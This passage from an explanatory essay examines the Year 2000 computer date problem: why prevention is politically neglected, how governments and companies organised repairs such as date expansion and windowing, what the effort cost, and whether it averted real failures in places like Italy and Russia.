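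The study was not an experiment, so other explanations remain possible. Counties that had supported the president's party in the last election received more relief, and an administration might also favour places where its support was already growing. Healy and Malhotra got similar results when they compared counties matched on other characteristics, but matching can't remove unmeasured differences.

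There is also dispute over whether such voters are irrational. *Learning about Voter Rationality*, a theoretical article, examines what election evidence can show about this. A sensible voter might learn something about a president from the way relief arrives, but little from a levee that no flood has yet tested. Voters would then be failing to reward preparation because of what they can observe, and might reward it if it were more visible. Politicians face the same incentive whether or not these voters are irrational.

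Weak evidence suggests that voters reward preventive work more when it is visible. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters with local businesses. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the incumbent Democrats' vote share was 1.9 points more favourable in the counties that took part than in others. However, the government had chosen those communities, so they may have differed in other ways.

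Disasters can also make prevention popular for a while. Experts had called California's levees a "ticking time bomb" months before Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005. After the storm, 64 percent of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion in borrowing for flood control. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent named hurricane protection as their top concern. Healy and Malhotra take this as a sign of fading interest, but some of the drop may come from the change in measure, since the first figure counts people's top two choices and the second counts only their first.

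### Predictable surprises

Bazerman and Michael Watkins brought together many of these causes in their 2004 book *Predictable Surprises*. They use the term for events that catch an organisation off guard even though its leaders had all the information they needed to foresee them. Their main examples are the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the collapse of the energy company Enron. Before the 2001 attacks, the US government knew that hijackers had tried to crash an airliner into the Eiffel Tower in 1994, and official reports had described poor screening at American airports.

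They attribute such failures to psychological, organisational and political barriers, and warn that removing one kind will leave the others in place. Their article, which West summarises in *Best In Brief*, divides prevention into recognising a threat, giving it priority and mobilising people to deal with it. This division helps to show where prevention failed. At Anderson's bank, for example, his manager recognised the date error, but the board would not give it priority.

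It is much less clear whether people using the account could have separated real warnings from false ones in advance. The definition requires a disaster that surprised people, and both main examples were identified after the event. The same is true of nearly all the cases listed in MDWiki's *Predictable surprise*, including the subprime mortgage crisis and the response to Hurricane Katrina. A collection of disasters can show that warnings came first, but not how often similar warnings were not followed by a disaster. In *Big Thinkers Often Make Big Mistakes*, the journalist Dan Gardner similarly criticised the habit of celebrating famous forecasters' hits and ignoring their misses.

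Suppose 10 out of 100 warnings are real. The signs of a predictable surprise are present in 9 of the 10 real cases, but also in 45 of the 90 false ones. A researcher who studies only the disasters will find the signs in 90 percent of them and may think them reliable. An official who acts whenever the signs are present will act 54 times and be right 9 times, or one in six. Acting could still be worthwhile if repairs were cheap and disasters expensive, but the official would need to know the number of false alarms to tell.

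Bazerman accepts that nobody could have known that terrorists would use four planes to attack New York and Washington, but argues that a surprise can be predictable even when its details are uncertain. However, the vaguer a warning is, the more events will seem to confirm it. An unsigned blog review, *Predictable Surprises, by Bazerman and Watkins* (2005), objected that the deaths on 11 September equalled those of 41 ordinary airline crashes at once, which no airline could reasonably have foreseen. It calculated that airlines would have saved money by opposing better security even if the yearly chance of disaster had been 10 percent. If this is correct, it still doesn't show that society was right to leave the weakness alone, because others bore much of the loss.

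Bazerman called some dangers, including climate change, predictable surprises before most of the expected harm had occurred. But his confidence about climate change came from climate scientists, and the theory of predictable surprises explained only why governments were ignoring those scientists.

The Year 2000 error fits the account just as well. Managers knew about the fault, it would not go away by itself, and they had to pay for the repair years before any benefit. This would also have been true if the fault had threatened only a few wrong dates on invoices, and only tests on unrepaired systems could show how serious the fault was.

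## How was the Year 2000 repair organised?

Programmers were among the first to warn about two-digit years, and some managers dismissed their warnings. Peter de Jager, a young Canadian with a mathematics degree, started work as a computer operator at IBM in the autumn of 1977. According to Time's *The History And The Hype*, his first task was to start up a nationwide banking system. As he typed 77 for the year, he wondered whether the century made any difference to the machine. He told his manager that the computer would not work in 2000. The manager laughed and asked how old he was. In a documentary released in 2023, de Jager recalled that management told him to relax because the problem was 23 years away, and that he did relax. Time reported that Bob Bemer, an older programmer, met only derision for his warnings before he retired in 1982.

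The advice to relax was reasonable in 1977, because a company could expect to scrap most of its programs long before 1999. Thomas quotes Alan Greenspan, then head of the US central bank, who told Congress in 1998 that he had written such programs in the 1960s and 1970s and that it had never occurred to him that they would last more than a few years. MIT Technology Review's *Why 2K?* (1999) gives the same explanation and adds that programmers were too excited about future applications to worry about old ones.

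Programmers kept writing new programs with two-digit years, partly so that they would work with existing data. The US government had made two-digit years its standard in 1968. It began to recommend four digits in 1988, but only for data that agencies exchanged, according to *Background*, the opening chapter of the National Academies' Air Force study. Most organisations thought changing their data would cost far more than the fault would.

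In September 1993 de Jager published "Doomsday 2000", a three-page article in the trade newspaper Computerworld. He compared the computer industry to a driver about to hit the car in front, except that time was not slowing down for the industry. Managers still had little to gain from listening. In gihyo.jp's *Pacific Connection*, James A. Jones, director of the Year 2000 Group consultancy, called the repair an "unplanned, out-of-budget expense" with no sponsor. In 1995 the Air Force had three people working on the problem at its headquarters, and one of them recalled feeling like a vacuum cleaner salesman. That May, a British survey of 535 organisations found that 70 percent of computer managers but only 15 percent of senior managers were fully aware of the fault. Only 8 percent of the organisations had carried out a full audit.

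### Finding the faults

US federal agencies followed a plan with five phases. Staff had to convince their managers (awareness), find the faults (assessment), repair them (renovation), test the repairs (validation) and put the repaired systems into service (implementation).

Finding the faults began with an inventory of every system that might contain one. According to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review of the programme's lessons, John Koskinen, who led the federal effort from 1998, said that no federal agency had previously had a complete list of its computer systems. *Background* explains why with a story from an air base in Illinois. The commander could point across the street at a roof that did not meet the building code, but nobody could point at a computer system in the same way, or easily find out where it ended and who was using it.

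The inventory also had to cover faults that a search for two-digit years might miss. Some programmers had used 99 as the year to mark the last record in a file, so their programs would go wrong in 1999. Others knew that century years are usually not leap years but had forgotten the exception for years divisible by 400, so their programs would skip 29 February 2000. Shop-bought software had faults too. A consultancy quoted in Prospect's *The year 2000 bomb* tested 4,000 popular packages for personal computers and found that 64.2 percent could mishandle dates in some way, though many of these made only occasional mistakes.

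Finding each fault in factory equipment took a lot of checking. The food company Kraft tested 832 of the small computers that control its production lines. About 83 of them used dates, and about three of those had a fault. Kraft still had reason to test them all, because it would have to destroy any food it could not show to be properly cooked.

Agencies then had to decide what to repair first. In April 1998 GAO recommended that the government set priorities across all its agencies. In March 1999 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, named 42 programmes (later 43) whose failure would hurt the public most, including food stamps and Medicare, and made one agency responsible for each.

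The Air Force ranked its systems too, but senior officers often ignored the ranking. One manager spent two or three days answering questions from the Pentagon about systems in the lowest category, whose users would have switched to pencil and paper if the systems failed. Staff at another base spent months on an inventory that included checking whether a Toyota Land Cruiser could handle the year 2000 date. According to the National Academies, senior officers ignored the ranking because a foreseeable failure could end their careers, whereas computer managers were used to dealing with small failures every day.

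### Two ways to repair a date

Suppose a bank makes a five-year loan in 1998 and stores the years as 98 and 03. Its program calculates the loan's length by subtracting the first year from the second, and gets 3 − 98 = −95 years.

Engineers could repair this by expanding the date, which means storing all four digits of the year. The program then calculates 2003 − 1998 = 5. Expansion works until the year 9999, but engineers had to convert every stored date and change every program, screen and form that used one. They had to make these changes at about the same time, because an unconverted program would misread the converted data.

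Windowing is quicker because it does not change the stored data. The programmer picks a cut-off year, say 30, and adds a rule to read 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029, and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. The program then reads 98 as 1998 and 03 as 2003, and again calculates a gap of five years.

But a window covers only 100 years. If the same bank calculates how old a customer born in 1925 is in 2000, the program reads the birth year 25 as 2025 and gets an age of −25.

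| Method | Length of a loan from 1998 to 2003 | Age in 2000 of someone born in 1925 |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | −95 | −25 |
| Expansion | 5 | 75 |
| Windowing, cut-off year 30 | 5 | −25 |

A cut-off year of 10 would give the customer's correct age, but the program would read a loan ending in 2012 as ending in 1912. Windowing therefore suits records that cover a short period, such as loans, better than dates of birth. It also postpones the fault instead of removing it. A program with a cut-off year of 30 will fail on dates in 2030, just as some programs with an earlier cut-off failed in 2020.

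Some makers of personal computers built a similar rule into the software that starts the machine. It read 00 to 79 as 2000 to 2079, and 80 to 99 as 1980 to 1999. This window worked well because the operating system did not accept dates before 1980 anyway. Power engineers in Uruguay had used a related trick in the late 1960s, while trying to predict the flow of a river from records going back to 1890. Their database had room for only two digits for the year, so they invented a code in which 01 stood for 1890.

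Two repaired programs could still fail when they exchanged data. If one bank chose a cut-off year of 30 and another chose 40, the first bank's program would read 35 as 1935 and the second's would read it as 2035. Mixing two-digit and four-digit years also caused trouble. At the US nuclear weapons site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, part of the system that tracks nuclear material began naming its files with four-digit years after the date changed, but the software that transferred the files expected two digits. Staff transferred the data on magnetic tape until they corrected the fault.

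### Testing and contingency planning

Testing each system separately could miss faults like Oak Ridge's, which lie between systems, so agencies also had to run end-to-end tests, in which data passes through every system involved in a task, including those of other organisations. The Department of Housing and Urban Development listed its connections with other systems and ranked them by risk. It tested the riskiest, and those with outside partners, first with the current date and then with a future one. The Defense Department traced the path information took through its computers during each main military task, then tested all the systems along that path together. It reported 31 major end-to-end tests, 36 operational evaluations and 56 large tests of connected systems.

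As it became clear that no organisation could test every combination of systems and dates, planners paid more attention to what they would do if a repair failed. Only two of the 52 steps in GAO's 1997 guide concerned contingency plans, but a year later GAO published a whole guide on the subject. In the spring of 1999, Air Force planners realised that if they found a serious fault late, they might not be able to repair it before they had to start preparing the fallback. Repairs and fallback preparations then competed for the same people.

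Under Operation Abacus, the Canadian Forces prepared to help civilian authorities if the date error interrupted essential services. The plan could have reduced the harm from an interruption even if nobody had foreseen which system would fail, but it did not make an interruption less likely.

### What could Washington make people do?

The US government could give orders to its own departments, but it had much less power over states and private companies, which ran most of the systems people relied on.

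Congress used publicity to push federal agencies to repair their systems. A House subcommittee chaired by Stephen Horn held the first hearing on the date error in April 1996, and committees in both houses held more than 100 hearings within four years. Horn's subcommittee also graded the agencies, and newspapers printed the grades. In September 1997, the subcommittee gave the Defense Department a C-minus. The Energy Department reported that the grades got its senior managers' attention. An Air Force official said Horn "probably did more to spur this whole process on than anybody."

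The Senate set up the Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem in April 1998. The committee could investigate but not propose laws, so the Senate's leaders chose members who also sat on committees that could propose them, according to the committee's report, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*.

GAO could inspect agencies and recommend changes but could not enforce them. It produced more than 160 reports and statements to Congress on the Year 2000 problem. In January 1998 it found that the Federal Aviation Administration had nobody in charge of the repair, an incomplete inventory and no schedule. The agency set up a programme office in response, and by September 1999 GAO judged its progress excellent.

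OMB had more direct power because it oversaw the agencies' budgets. From May 1997 it required the 24 largest agencies to report every quarter, and it later required monthly reports from the slowest. In early 1998 it brought forward the deadline for finishing repairs by three months, to September 1998, and the deadline for putting them into service by eight months, to March 1999. Only 13 of the 24 agencies met the March deadline. According to OMB, the share of the agencies' essential systems that could handle the date change rose from 21 percent in May 1997 to 99.9 percent in December 1999. The agencies supplied these figures themselves, although GAO had pressed for independent checks and OMB had begun to require them.

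Congress also passed a law in October 1998 that set aside $3.35 billion for emergency repairs, including $1.1 billion for the Defense Department. The Treasury said it could not have repaired some of its essential systems without the money.

Private companies were harder to influence. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, requires companies to tell shareholders about serious risks. In November 1997 Senator Robert Bennett introduced a bill that would have required the commission to demand more information about the date error. The commission increased its efforts, but the companies' reports in March 1998 said very little about the problem. Some companies left it out because they did not consider it a serious threat to their business. According to the Senate committee, many companies privately told its staff that they would rather pay a fine than see their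 share price fall. The commission issued further guidance after a hearing in June 1998.

### Koskinen's council

Bennett had also asked President Clinton to appoint a Year 2000 "czar". In February 1998 Clinton signed Executive Order 13073, which set up the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, and Koskinen became its chair. Clinton made agency heads responsible for giving the repair the highest priority. The chair was to oversee their work, speak for the government, coordinate with the states and encourage private companies to act. The order gave him no power to compel companies to make repairs. In his online book *Year 2000 Recession?*, the economist Edward Yardeni (1998) headed one section "Clinton's New Council Too Weak".

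Koskinen thought that giving orders would have taken too long. He said in Government Technology's *The Lessons of Y2K* that companies cooperated once they saw that the council wanted to take part rather than tell them what to do. In Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic*, he said that the council listed 25 areas in which computer failures would cause serious problems for the country, such as electricity, medicines and water treatment. It then asked the national trade association in each area to organise the work with a federal agency. Many of the associations replied that they wrote policy papers and lobbied but had never run an operation. Koskinen let each agency choose its own representative on the council, as long as that person could make decisions on the spot.

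He also used embarrassment to get state governors to pay attention. He invited every state to send its Year 2000 coordinator to a meeting. A state without one would quickly appoint somebody, because no governor wanted to be the only one without a plan.

Koskinen's approach worked partly because other people had stronger powers than he did. Federal agencies that fell behind had to answer to the Office of Management and Budget and, in one case, meet with the Vice President. Regulators examined banks' preparations. If a company had no regulator and no auditor worried about the problem, the council could offer it only information and encouragement.

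### Two laws about lawsuits

Soon after Koskinen started, representatives of the finance and telecommunications industries told him that their lawyers would not let companies share information about the date error. Companies that cooperated with competitors might break the laws against price-fixing and other collusion, and a company that gave out incorrect information might be sued. Not sharing information was expensive, because each company had to find the same faults itself. An aluminium plant shut down on 31 December 1996 because its control software could not handle the 366th day of a leap year. Staff at a sister plant in Tasmania, which ran the same software, heard about the shutdown in time to override the controls by hand, saving millions of dollars.

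The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which became law in October 1998, gave companies limited protection if they shared information in good faith. Koskinen had needed every member of both houses to consent, because there was no time for the normal procedure. Afterwards, several large telephone companies offered to share what they had learned with smaller ones, and electricity industry leaders held regional conferences about faulty chips and how to test for them. The law did not require companies to share information, and many organisations still kept the details of their tests private.

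A second law, in July 1999, limited lawsuits over the failures themselves. A company could defend itself with records showing that it had made a reasonable, good-faith effort to find and repair the fault, so the law encouraged companies to document their efforts as well as make them. The Air Force had already set itself a stricter standard, which it called "due diligence" and never defined. One official said that staff could leave a possible fault alone only if they could guarantee that it would never cause an error, which nobody could do. This standard led to much of the checking of low-priority equipment.

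### Britain and the international effort

Britain relied mainly on persuasion. In 1996 the Conservative government backed Taskforce 2000, a joint public and private body that raised awareness among companies. The Labour government that took office in 1997 wanted a better-funded body with full state backing, so it set up Action 2000 with £1 million, later raised to £17 million. The two bodies worked side by side. In 1998 the government set aside £70 million to help small and medium-sized businesses learn to check and repair their systems. According to Thomas, the threat that auditors might not approve a company's accounts did more to start repairs, although some suppliers used this threat to sell customers upgrades they did not need.

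Nobody had the power to give orders internationally. Koskinen found in 1998 that the United Nations would not take on the problem by itself, so he worked with Pakistan's ambassador, Ahmad Kamal, to invite member states to a meeting that December. He hoped for about 30 countries, and more than 120 came. In February 1999 the World Bank paid to set up the International Y2K Cooperation Center in Washington under UN auspices. The center officially belonged to neither organisation, so it could deal with governments without waiting for formal approval.

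The International Y2K Cooperation Center could not inspect or penalise a country. It sent bulletins to more than 400 people in over 170 countries about every ten days, and helped to organise 45 conferences. Wealthier countries gave more than $100 million in direct aid for repairs, and the World Bank lent another $169 million. Information was probably more valuable than the money to countries that started late. According to the centre's final report (2000), nobody knew at first which parts of a power station or telephone network might contain a faulty chip. Serious faults turned out to be limited to a few situations, so countries that started later could check those first.

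### How much did it cost?

Estimates of the worldwide cost differ by hundreds of billions of dollars. De Jager first forecast $50 billion to $70 billion, while the consultancy Gartner warned that the repair could cost $300 billion to $600 billion. Later figures for worldwide spending range from about $200 billion to more than $300 billion, so de Jager's forecast was too low and the top of Gartner's range was too high. The International Y2K Cooperation Center also estimated about $200 billion, but it counted only spending by private organisations.

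Cost forecasts were unreliable partly because experts misjudged the price of repairs. In 1996 they expected a shortage of programmers to push it above four dollars per line of code by 1998, but it fell to a few cents. The US Social Security Administration had over 50 million lines to check. Paying for work on every line would have cost more than $200 million at four dollars a line, or more than $1.5 million at three cents.

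Estimates made afterwards also differ because people disagree about what counts as a Year 2000 cost. One Air Force unit used Year 2000 money to replace generators that dated from 1948. Counting the full price of new equipment gives a higher total than counting only the cost of replacing it early. An Air Force manager complained that the official figures left out much of the time staff had spent on the problem. Some organisations did not know what they had spent. GAO found in 1999 that the District of Columbia could not reliably track its costs.

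Comparisons between countries have the same weakness. The centre's index of spending in 50 countries, adjusted for the number of automated systems in each, ranged from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden. The centre attributed the gap partly to the cheaper tools available to countries that started late, and partly to some countries' costs being easier to see than others'. None of these totals can show whether the spending was necessary, because that depends on what would have happened without it.

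### The official lessons

In its 2000 review, GAO credited the result to pressure from Congress, strong central leadership, partnerships with companies and states, open communication, and extra staff and money. It also praised the new inventories and testing methods, which agencies could use again. But GAO had helped to run the programme it was judging. It had written the guides that agencies followed, and it drew many of its lessons from a meeting of 22 people, including Koskinen, Horn and Bennett. Nine agencies also sent in lessons, which GAO did not check for validity.

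GAO wanted Congress to create a permanent chief information officer for the whole government, who would do for computer security what Koskinen had done for the date error. OMB objected that the Year 2000 problem had been much simpler, because it was finite and had a fixed deadline, while threats to computer security change rapidly. OMB had an interest in opposing the plan, since the new officer would have taken over some of its work, but its objection is still a good one. The council and the centre both closed within months of the deadline, which a programme defending computers against new attacks could not do because its work would never be finished.

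Koskinen, who was also judging his own work, thought his greatest achievement was getting everyone to agree that the repair was important. He advised leaders who knew nothing about computers to ask at every meeting how it was going. He also favoured candour with the public. When the oil and gas industry worried that people would panic if it reported being only 40 percent finished, he answered that people would believe the report, because a liar would claim to have finished. He acknowledged that the clear deadline had helped, since people find it easier to put off longer-term problems. He feared that the repair had gone "too well" and that people would therefore ignore the next warning.

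The National Academies did not run the Air Force's programme, but they worked with the Air Force to study it and relied heavily on interviews with its staff. They found that the repair had succeeded in that little went wrong, but that the Air Force had struggled to tell serious risks from trivial ones and had no basis for deciding when it had done enough. Its staff estimated that they had changed up to half of the computer equipment in their inventory, but only 2 to 5 percent of other equipment, such as alarms and generators.

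The study recommended that the Air Force protect its computers against accidental failures as seriously as against attacks, and that it keep its inventories up to date. A complete list of systems, however, would also help an enemy choose targets. Above all, the study recommended that commanders treat computer risks as a matter for the whole organisation. They had learned to do so during the Year 2000 repair, but according to one official, the Air Force then handed the protection of its essential systems back to its computer and communications staff, who had to start persuading everyone else again.

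## Did the Year 2000 repair prevent a disaster?

The date passed with few serious failures anywhere in the world. Arguments about why often confuse whether unrepaired systems would have failed with whether organisations spent their money well. Repair work can prevent real failures and still be a poor use of money. For example, a company might pay to prevent a failure that somebody could have fixed afterwards in an hour for less, or pay to check a thousand harmless devices to find one dangerous fault.

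### Quiggin's case against the repair

Quiggin argued that organisations had wasted most of the money. He relied mainly on places that had done little, because a quiet New Year there is much stronger evidence about the danger than one where systems had been repaired. Italy's official Year 2000 body met for the first time in February 1999. With months to go, its head estimated that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. By Quiggin's account, Eastern Europe and the poorer countries ignored the problem almost entirely. In November 1999 Britain's Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around New Year, but little went wrong there. Small firms and schools that had not repaired their computers also reopened in January with few problems.

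Quiggin thought people could have predicted the lack of critical failures in 2000. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their accounting programs had to handle the new date early. Gartner had estimated that 35 percent of failures would occur in 1999, which implied almost twice as many in 2000. Nobody had reported a critical system failure in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero, even without further repairs.

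Zero is a fair best guess, but the true number could have been higher. If critical failures happen independently and at random, a year with none is compatible with an average of three a year at the usual 95 percent level. On Gartner's proportions, there could then have been as many as five or six in 2000. The early financial year also tested only programs that looked ahead. Equipment that read the current date from its own clock would not encounter a 2000 date until midnight on 31 December, so Chrysler's assembly plant would probably have run normally throughout 1999.

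Quiggin's separate argument about equipment with built-in chips held up well. A brief loss of power, such as a battery change, resets the clock in such a device. If the device could not work without the right date, its owner would have found out long before 2000.

He was less convincing on leap years. He wrote that programs had been getting them wrong since the 1960s, and that the lack of publicity suggested the problems were too minor to report. But Thomas reported that the aluminium plant that shut down on the last day of 1996 suffered equipment damage and a long halt in production. Ordinary leap years were also a poor guide to 2000, because a program that applied the rule that century years are not leap years, but omitted the exception for those divisible by 400, would fail for the first time that February. DVIDS's *Y2K* reported that Pentagon tests had found almost as many faults from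 the leap year as from the change of century.

### What did Anderson find at Cambridge?

Ross Anderson's work at Cambridge University is unusual because he made a forecast, took part in an inspection and then revised the forecast, all before 2000. In July 1998 he told a seminar of departmental representatives that he put the chance of serious national disruption, such as a power cut of more than 48 hours, at about 5 percent, and of lesser disruption, such as the loss of local utilities in some regions, at about 15 percent. The most likely outcome, at about 60 percent, was that Britain would suffer indirectly from business failures abroad. The remaining 20 percent was for no measurable damage to the economy.

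Each department then listed its systems, picked out the ones its work depended on, and either tested them or asked the supplier. Anderson considered the university a good sample of small and medium-sized organisations, because its staff treated patients, ran particle accelerators and worked in ordinary offices, while its colleges operated much like hotels. Most systems were fine. The faulty equipment included personal computers that needed a new date in January, scanners that needed software from their makers, and instruments that researchers had built themselves and could repair when it suited them. The university replaced several radiation counters, two building entry systems and three intruder alarms.

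Anderson went through the replaced equipment and found no item whose unexpected failure would have caused a catastrophe. If an electronic entry system stopped, somebody could fit an ordinary lock in half an hour. The central accounting system worried him more. A project to replace it ran into trouble, so the university patched the old version. This left several departments with faulty programs of their own, but they could run a second copy of the program for orders placed after New Year or go back to paper; Anderson's own laboratory issued only 200 to 300 cheques a month.

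Anderson's conclusion that Cambridge could safely have waited until January applies only to the university's own work. The makers of its medical scanners had already written the corrected software, and he excluded those machines from his search for dangerous faults. He also pointed out that the university still depended on its electricity supply. An organisation whose suppliers repair everything can expect few problems in January even if it does nothing itself. Anderson's inspection could not show how Cambridge would have managed if its suppliers had also done nothing.

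His December 1999 forecast was much calmer than the previous year's. He wrote that many things might break but few would matter much. He still expected some major failures at industrial plants, and would not have been surprised if a British high street business or two collapsed or if air travel suffered a few months of mild chaos. Even this forecast was too pessimistic. In 1996 he had bought a secluded country house with a wood stove and a well, partly because of the date error. By December 1999 the well had broken, and he was unsure whether he would bother to fix it.

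### Faults that engineers found in time

Other organisations did find dangerous faults, several of which Thomas lists. In mid-1998 a Swedish nuclear operator set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down because they did not recognise the date. Britain's Ministry of Defence discovered that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. The US Coast Guard found errors that would have caused ships to lose steering control. BP Exploration told its consultants that one error on its oil platforms had justified the whole programme.

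These tests establish whether the equipment concerned would have failed without repair, but they are less useful for judging how bad the failures would have been. The Swedish reactor shut down, as a reactor should when its computers malfunction, but losing several power stations on one night would have been more serious. Thomas, who had led repair work professionally, also chose his examples from thousands of errors, so his list doesn't show how many tests found nothing.

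Early estimates of how common such faults were proved far too high. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips, the small processors built into other equipment, to fail. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) put the rate at 0.001 percent, based on tests from the last quarter of 1999. Thomas mentions an oil company with more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. It could have expected at least 800 failures at the earlier rate and probably none at the later one.

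Averages like these can mislead because some types of equipment were much riskier than others. Kraft found about three faulty controllers among the 832 on its production lines, a rate more than 300 times the revised average. By contrast, John Koskinen recalled in an interview in the National Communications System's *NS/EP Telecom News* (2000) that people had assumed lifts were at risk until about a year of testing found no problem with them. Heathrow's fear that failed lifts would close the airport was therefore probably groundless, but nobody could have known that without the tests.

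### Failures that happened anyway

Hundreds of systems failed despite the repairs, though most failures were trivial. A video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 for keeping a film for 100 years. A fault at a bank caused a one-day delay in $50 million of payments from Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people.

The most serious case that Thomas describes took much longer to be discovered. Nine British hospitals used a computer system called PathLAN to screen pregnant women for the risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The system had worked perfectly for ten years, but from January 2000 it calculated the women's dates of birth incorrectly. Because the risk rises with the mother's age, more than 150 women received wrong results. The hospitals told women in the high-risk group that they did not need further tests. The error emerged only when a health visitor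 in Yorkshire noticed that an unusually high number of babies were being born with Down's syndrome.

This case is a problem for fix on failure, because the policy depends on someone noticing the failure. A wrong risk score is harder to notice than a stopped ticket machine because it looks like any other number. PathLAN caused harm while it kept running, and Quiggin's exception for systems that cannot stop even briefly might not have covered it, since a hospital could probably have waited a day or two for a result.

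The best-known military failure resulted partly from a repair. A ground station of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, broke down at midnight Greenwich time. It lost contact with a satellite for two to three hours, as Myers reported in *In One of Few Problems, Link to Spy Satellite Fails* (2000). Thomas attributes this to a botched repair and says a further fix left only a trickle of data from five satellites for several days. On New Year's Eve the Pentagon had repeatedly said that the date error had not affected its systems. CBS News' *Blind Eyes In The Sky* quotes John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, as saying four days later that the event was significant but its consequences were not. At a later press conference, printed in the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2000), a spokesman denied a Chicago Tribune story about a possible vast loss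 of information.

Hurried replacements caused trouble too. After installing a new system, an Australian utility could no longer issue accurate bills or collect direct debits. It ran out of money, and the state government had to rescue it.

Nobody has a reliable count of the failures, partly because organisations had little reason to report faults they quickly fixed. According to the Senate committee, 32 countries told the International Y2K Cooperation Center they had no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. The committee could not verify the incidents on its own list or confirm that the date error had caused them. Other lists may be exaggerated. Thomas's includes 15 shutdowns of nuclear reactors in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States. The committee mentions minor faults at seven nuclear plants, none in safety systems, and problems with non-critical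 computers at two Spanish plants, so the claim of 15 shutdowns needs better evidence.

In late January 2000, managers of Year 2000 programmes from governments, companies and international bodies met in California to compare results. Umpleby (2001) reports in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* that they considered 80 percent of the failures insignificant. Another 16 percent had interrupted a service briefly, and 4 percent had caused a significant interruption.

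The managers also heard that faults were unusually easy to cope with on New Year's Eve. Many organisations had switched equipment off, and electricity use was only a third of normal, according to one report. Some power equipment failed, but other plants had so much spare capacity that customers never noticed. Engineers were also standing by at command centres around the world. The same faults might have caused power cuts on a busy weekday, so the lack of power cuts that night is weaker evidence about the electricity supply than it first appears.

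### Why were the unprepared countries quiet?

Defenders of the repair reply to Quiggin that countries which seemed to do nothing benefited from work done elsewhere. Much of their software and equipment came from international suppliers, who corrected it for all their customers. Only six to eight manufacturers, for instance, made the systems that balance the load in power grids, water networks and gas pipelines. Once people knew which models were faulty, a late starter could check only those. In mid-1999 the American chemical industry's association and the Environmental Protection Agency published a brochure that named the systems at risk in a chemical plant and explained how to fix them.

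Quiggin objected that this contradicts the official story, in which everyone had to check vast numbers of devices in detail. He was right, but the contradiction is evidence against the need for such checking and doesn't settle whether the faulty devices were dangerous. He also asked why Australia should not have copied Italy and waited. One country could have gained by waiting, but not every country could, because somebody had to find the faults first. Koskinen believed that if everybody had waited until early 1999, the largest banks would never have finished.

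The price of repairs fell to a few cents per line of code, which also helped late starters. Because repairs became so cheap, low spending is poor evidence that a country did little work. But cheap tools helped only the organisations that used them, so they cannot explain why a firm that made no repairs had no trouble.

Many countries also repaired computers by setting their clocks back, which cost almost nothing. A computer set to 1972 gets the weekdays and the leap day of 2000 right, and works well enough if nobody needs the correct year. The Senate committee thought that most repairs outside the United States were of this kind and would need replacing later.

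Another reply is that poorer countries had fewer computers to go wrong. Koskinen said that many of their power and telephone systems used analogue controls, with gauges instead of digital readouts. Quiggin accepted that this might be true of very poor countries but called it absurd for Italy. He added that, among countries with many computers, those with the oldest programs should have suffered most.

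Hamre admitted that the Pentagon had overestimated the risk abroad, and suggested that its analysts may have assumed that the rest of the world did business the way Americans did. Many American manufacturers kept small stocks and gave lorries a window of only 15 to 30 minutes to arrive at the loading dock, so even a short computer failure could have stopped production. A factory with a full storeroom and paper records could have carried on.

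**Italy.** Repairs made by companies and suppliers best explain Italy's case. The government did not appoint a coordinator until late 1998, and for several months he had no office, staff or budget. But when he began to check with the main utilities, they told him that they had already fixed the problem. Umpleby attributes this to multinational companies, which had been working with Italian utilities and important businesses without anyone telling the government. Motorola, for example, said it had paid overtime for support staff who helped keep paging and radio networks in Italy running over New Year.

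Spending figures also suggest that Italy did more than Quiggin acknowledged. Thomas quotes figures for three countries from the International Y2K Cooperation Center's spending index, which used the number of telephone lines as a rough measure of how much digital equipment a country had.

| Country | Spending in 1999 | Telephone lines in 1997 | Spending per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $34 billion | 172 million | $195 |
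| Italy | $2.5 billion | 26 million | $97 |
| Venezuela | $100 million | 2.6 million | $38 |

Italy spent half as much per line as the United States, which was still a substantial amount. The gap was probably wider over the whole programme, because Americans had done much of their work before 1999. Umpleby's account also relies on what managers told each other at a conference rather than on an inspection of the utilities.

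Many smaller Italian systems evidently went unrepaired. The Senate committee listed failures in the courthouses of Naples and Venice, a court system in Bari that erased its data for 1999, and problems in 20 small town governments. Italy coped with these failures, as Quiggin would have predicted.

In Russia, manual control and foreign help seem to have mattered most. In the spring of 1999, engineers learned that the systems monitoring nuclear reactors in Russia and Ukraine could not handle the year 2000. Shutting the reactors down would not have made them safe, because a reactor's core stays hot for months and its cooling pumps need electricity. Fossil-fuel power stations could not have supplied both the reactors and the public. Their automatic controls also had date faults, but staff ran the stations by hand. American and European organisations helped to repair the essential equipment.

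According to the committee's list, telephone switches failed in two places in Russia, and 8,900 people in the country's far east lost their heating when a boiler pump broke. Russia was less computerised than the United States, but it had enough vulnerable equipment to need repairs and fallbacks, so it is a poor example of a country that did nothing.

**South Korea** is the hardest of the three to explain. It had plenty of modern electronics, so a shortage of computers cannot be the reason. Anderson's contacts told him that Korean firms were doing nothing while British companies such as BT and Unilever were spending nine-figure sums. He reasoned that the two countries could not both be right, because they used similar equipment. But his information seems to date from 1997 or earlier, and Korean firms had time to repair a great deal after that.

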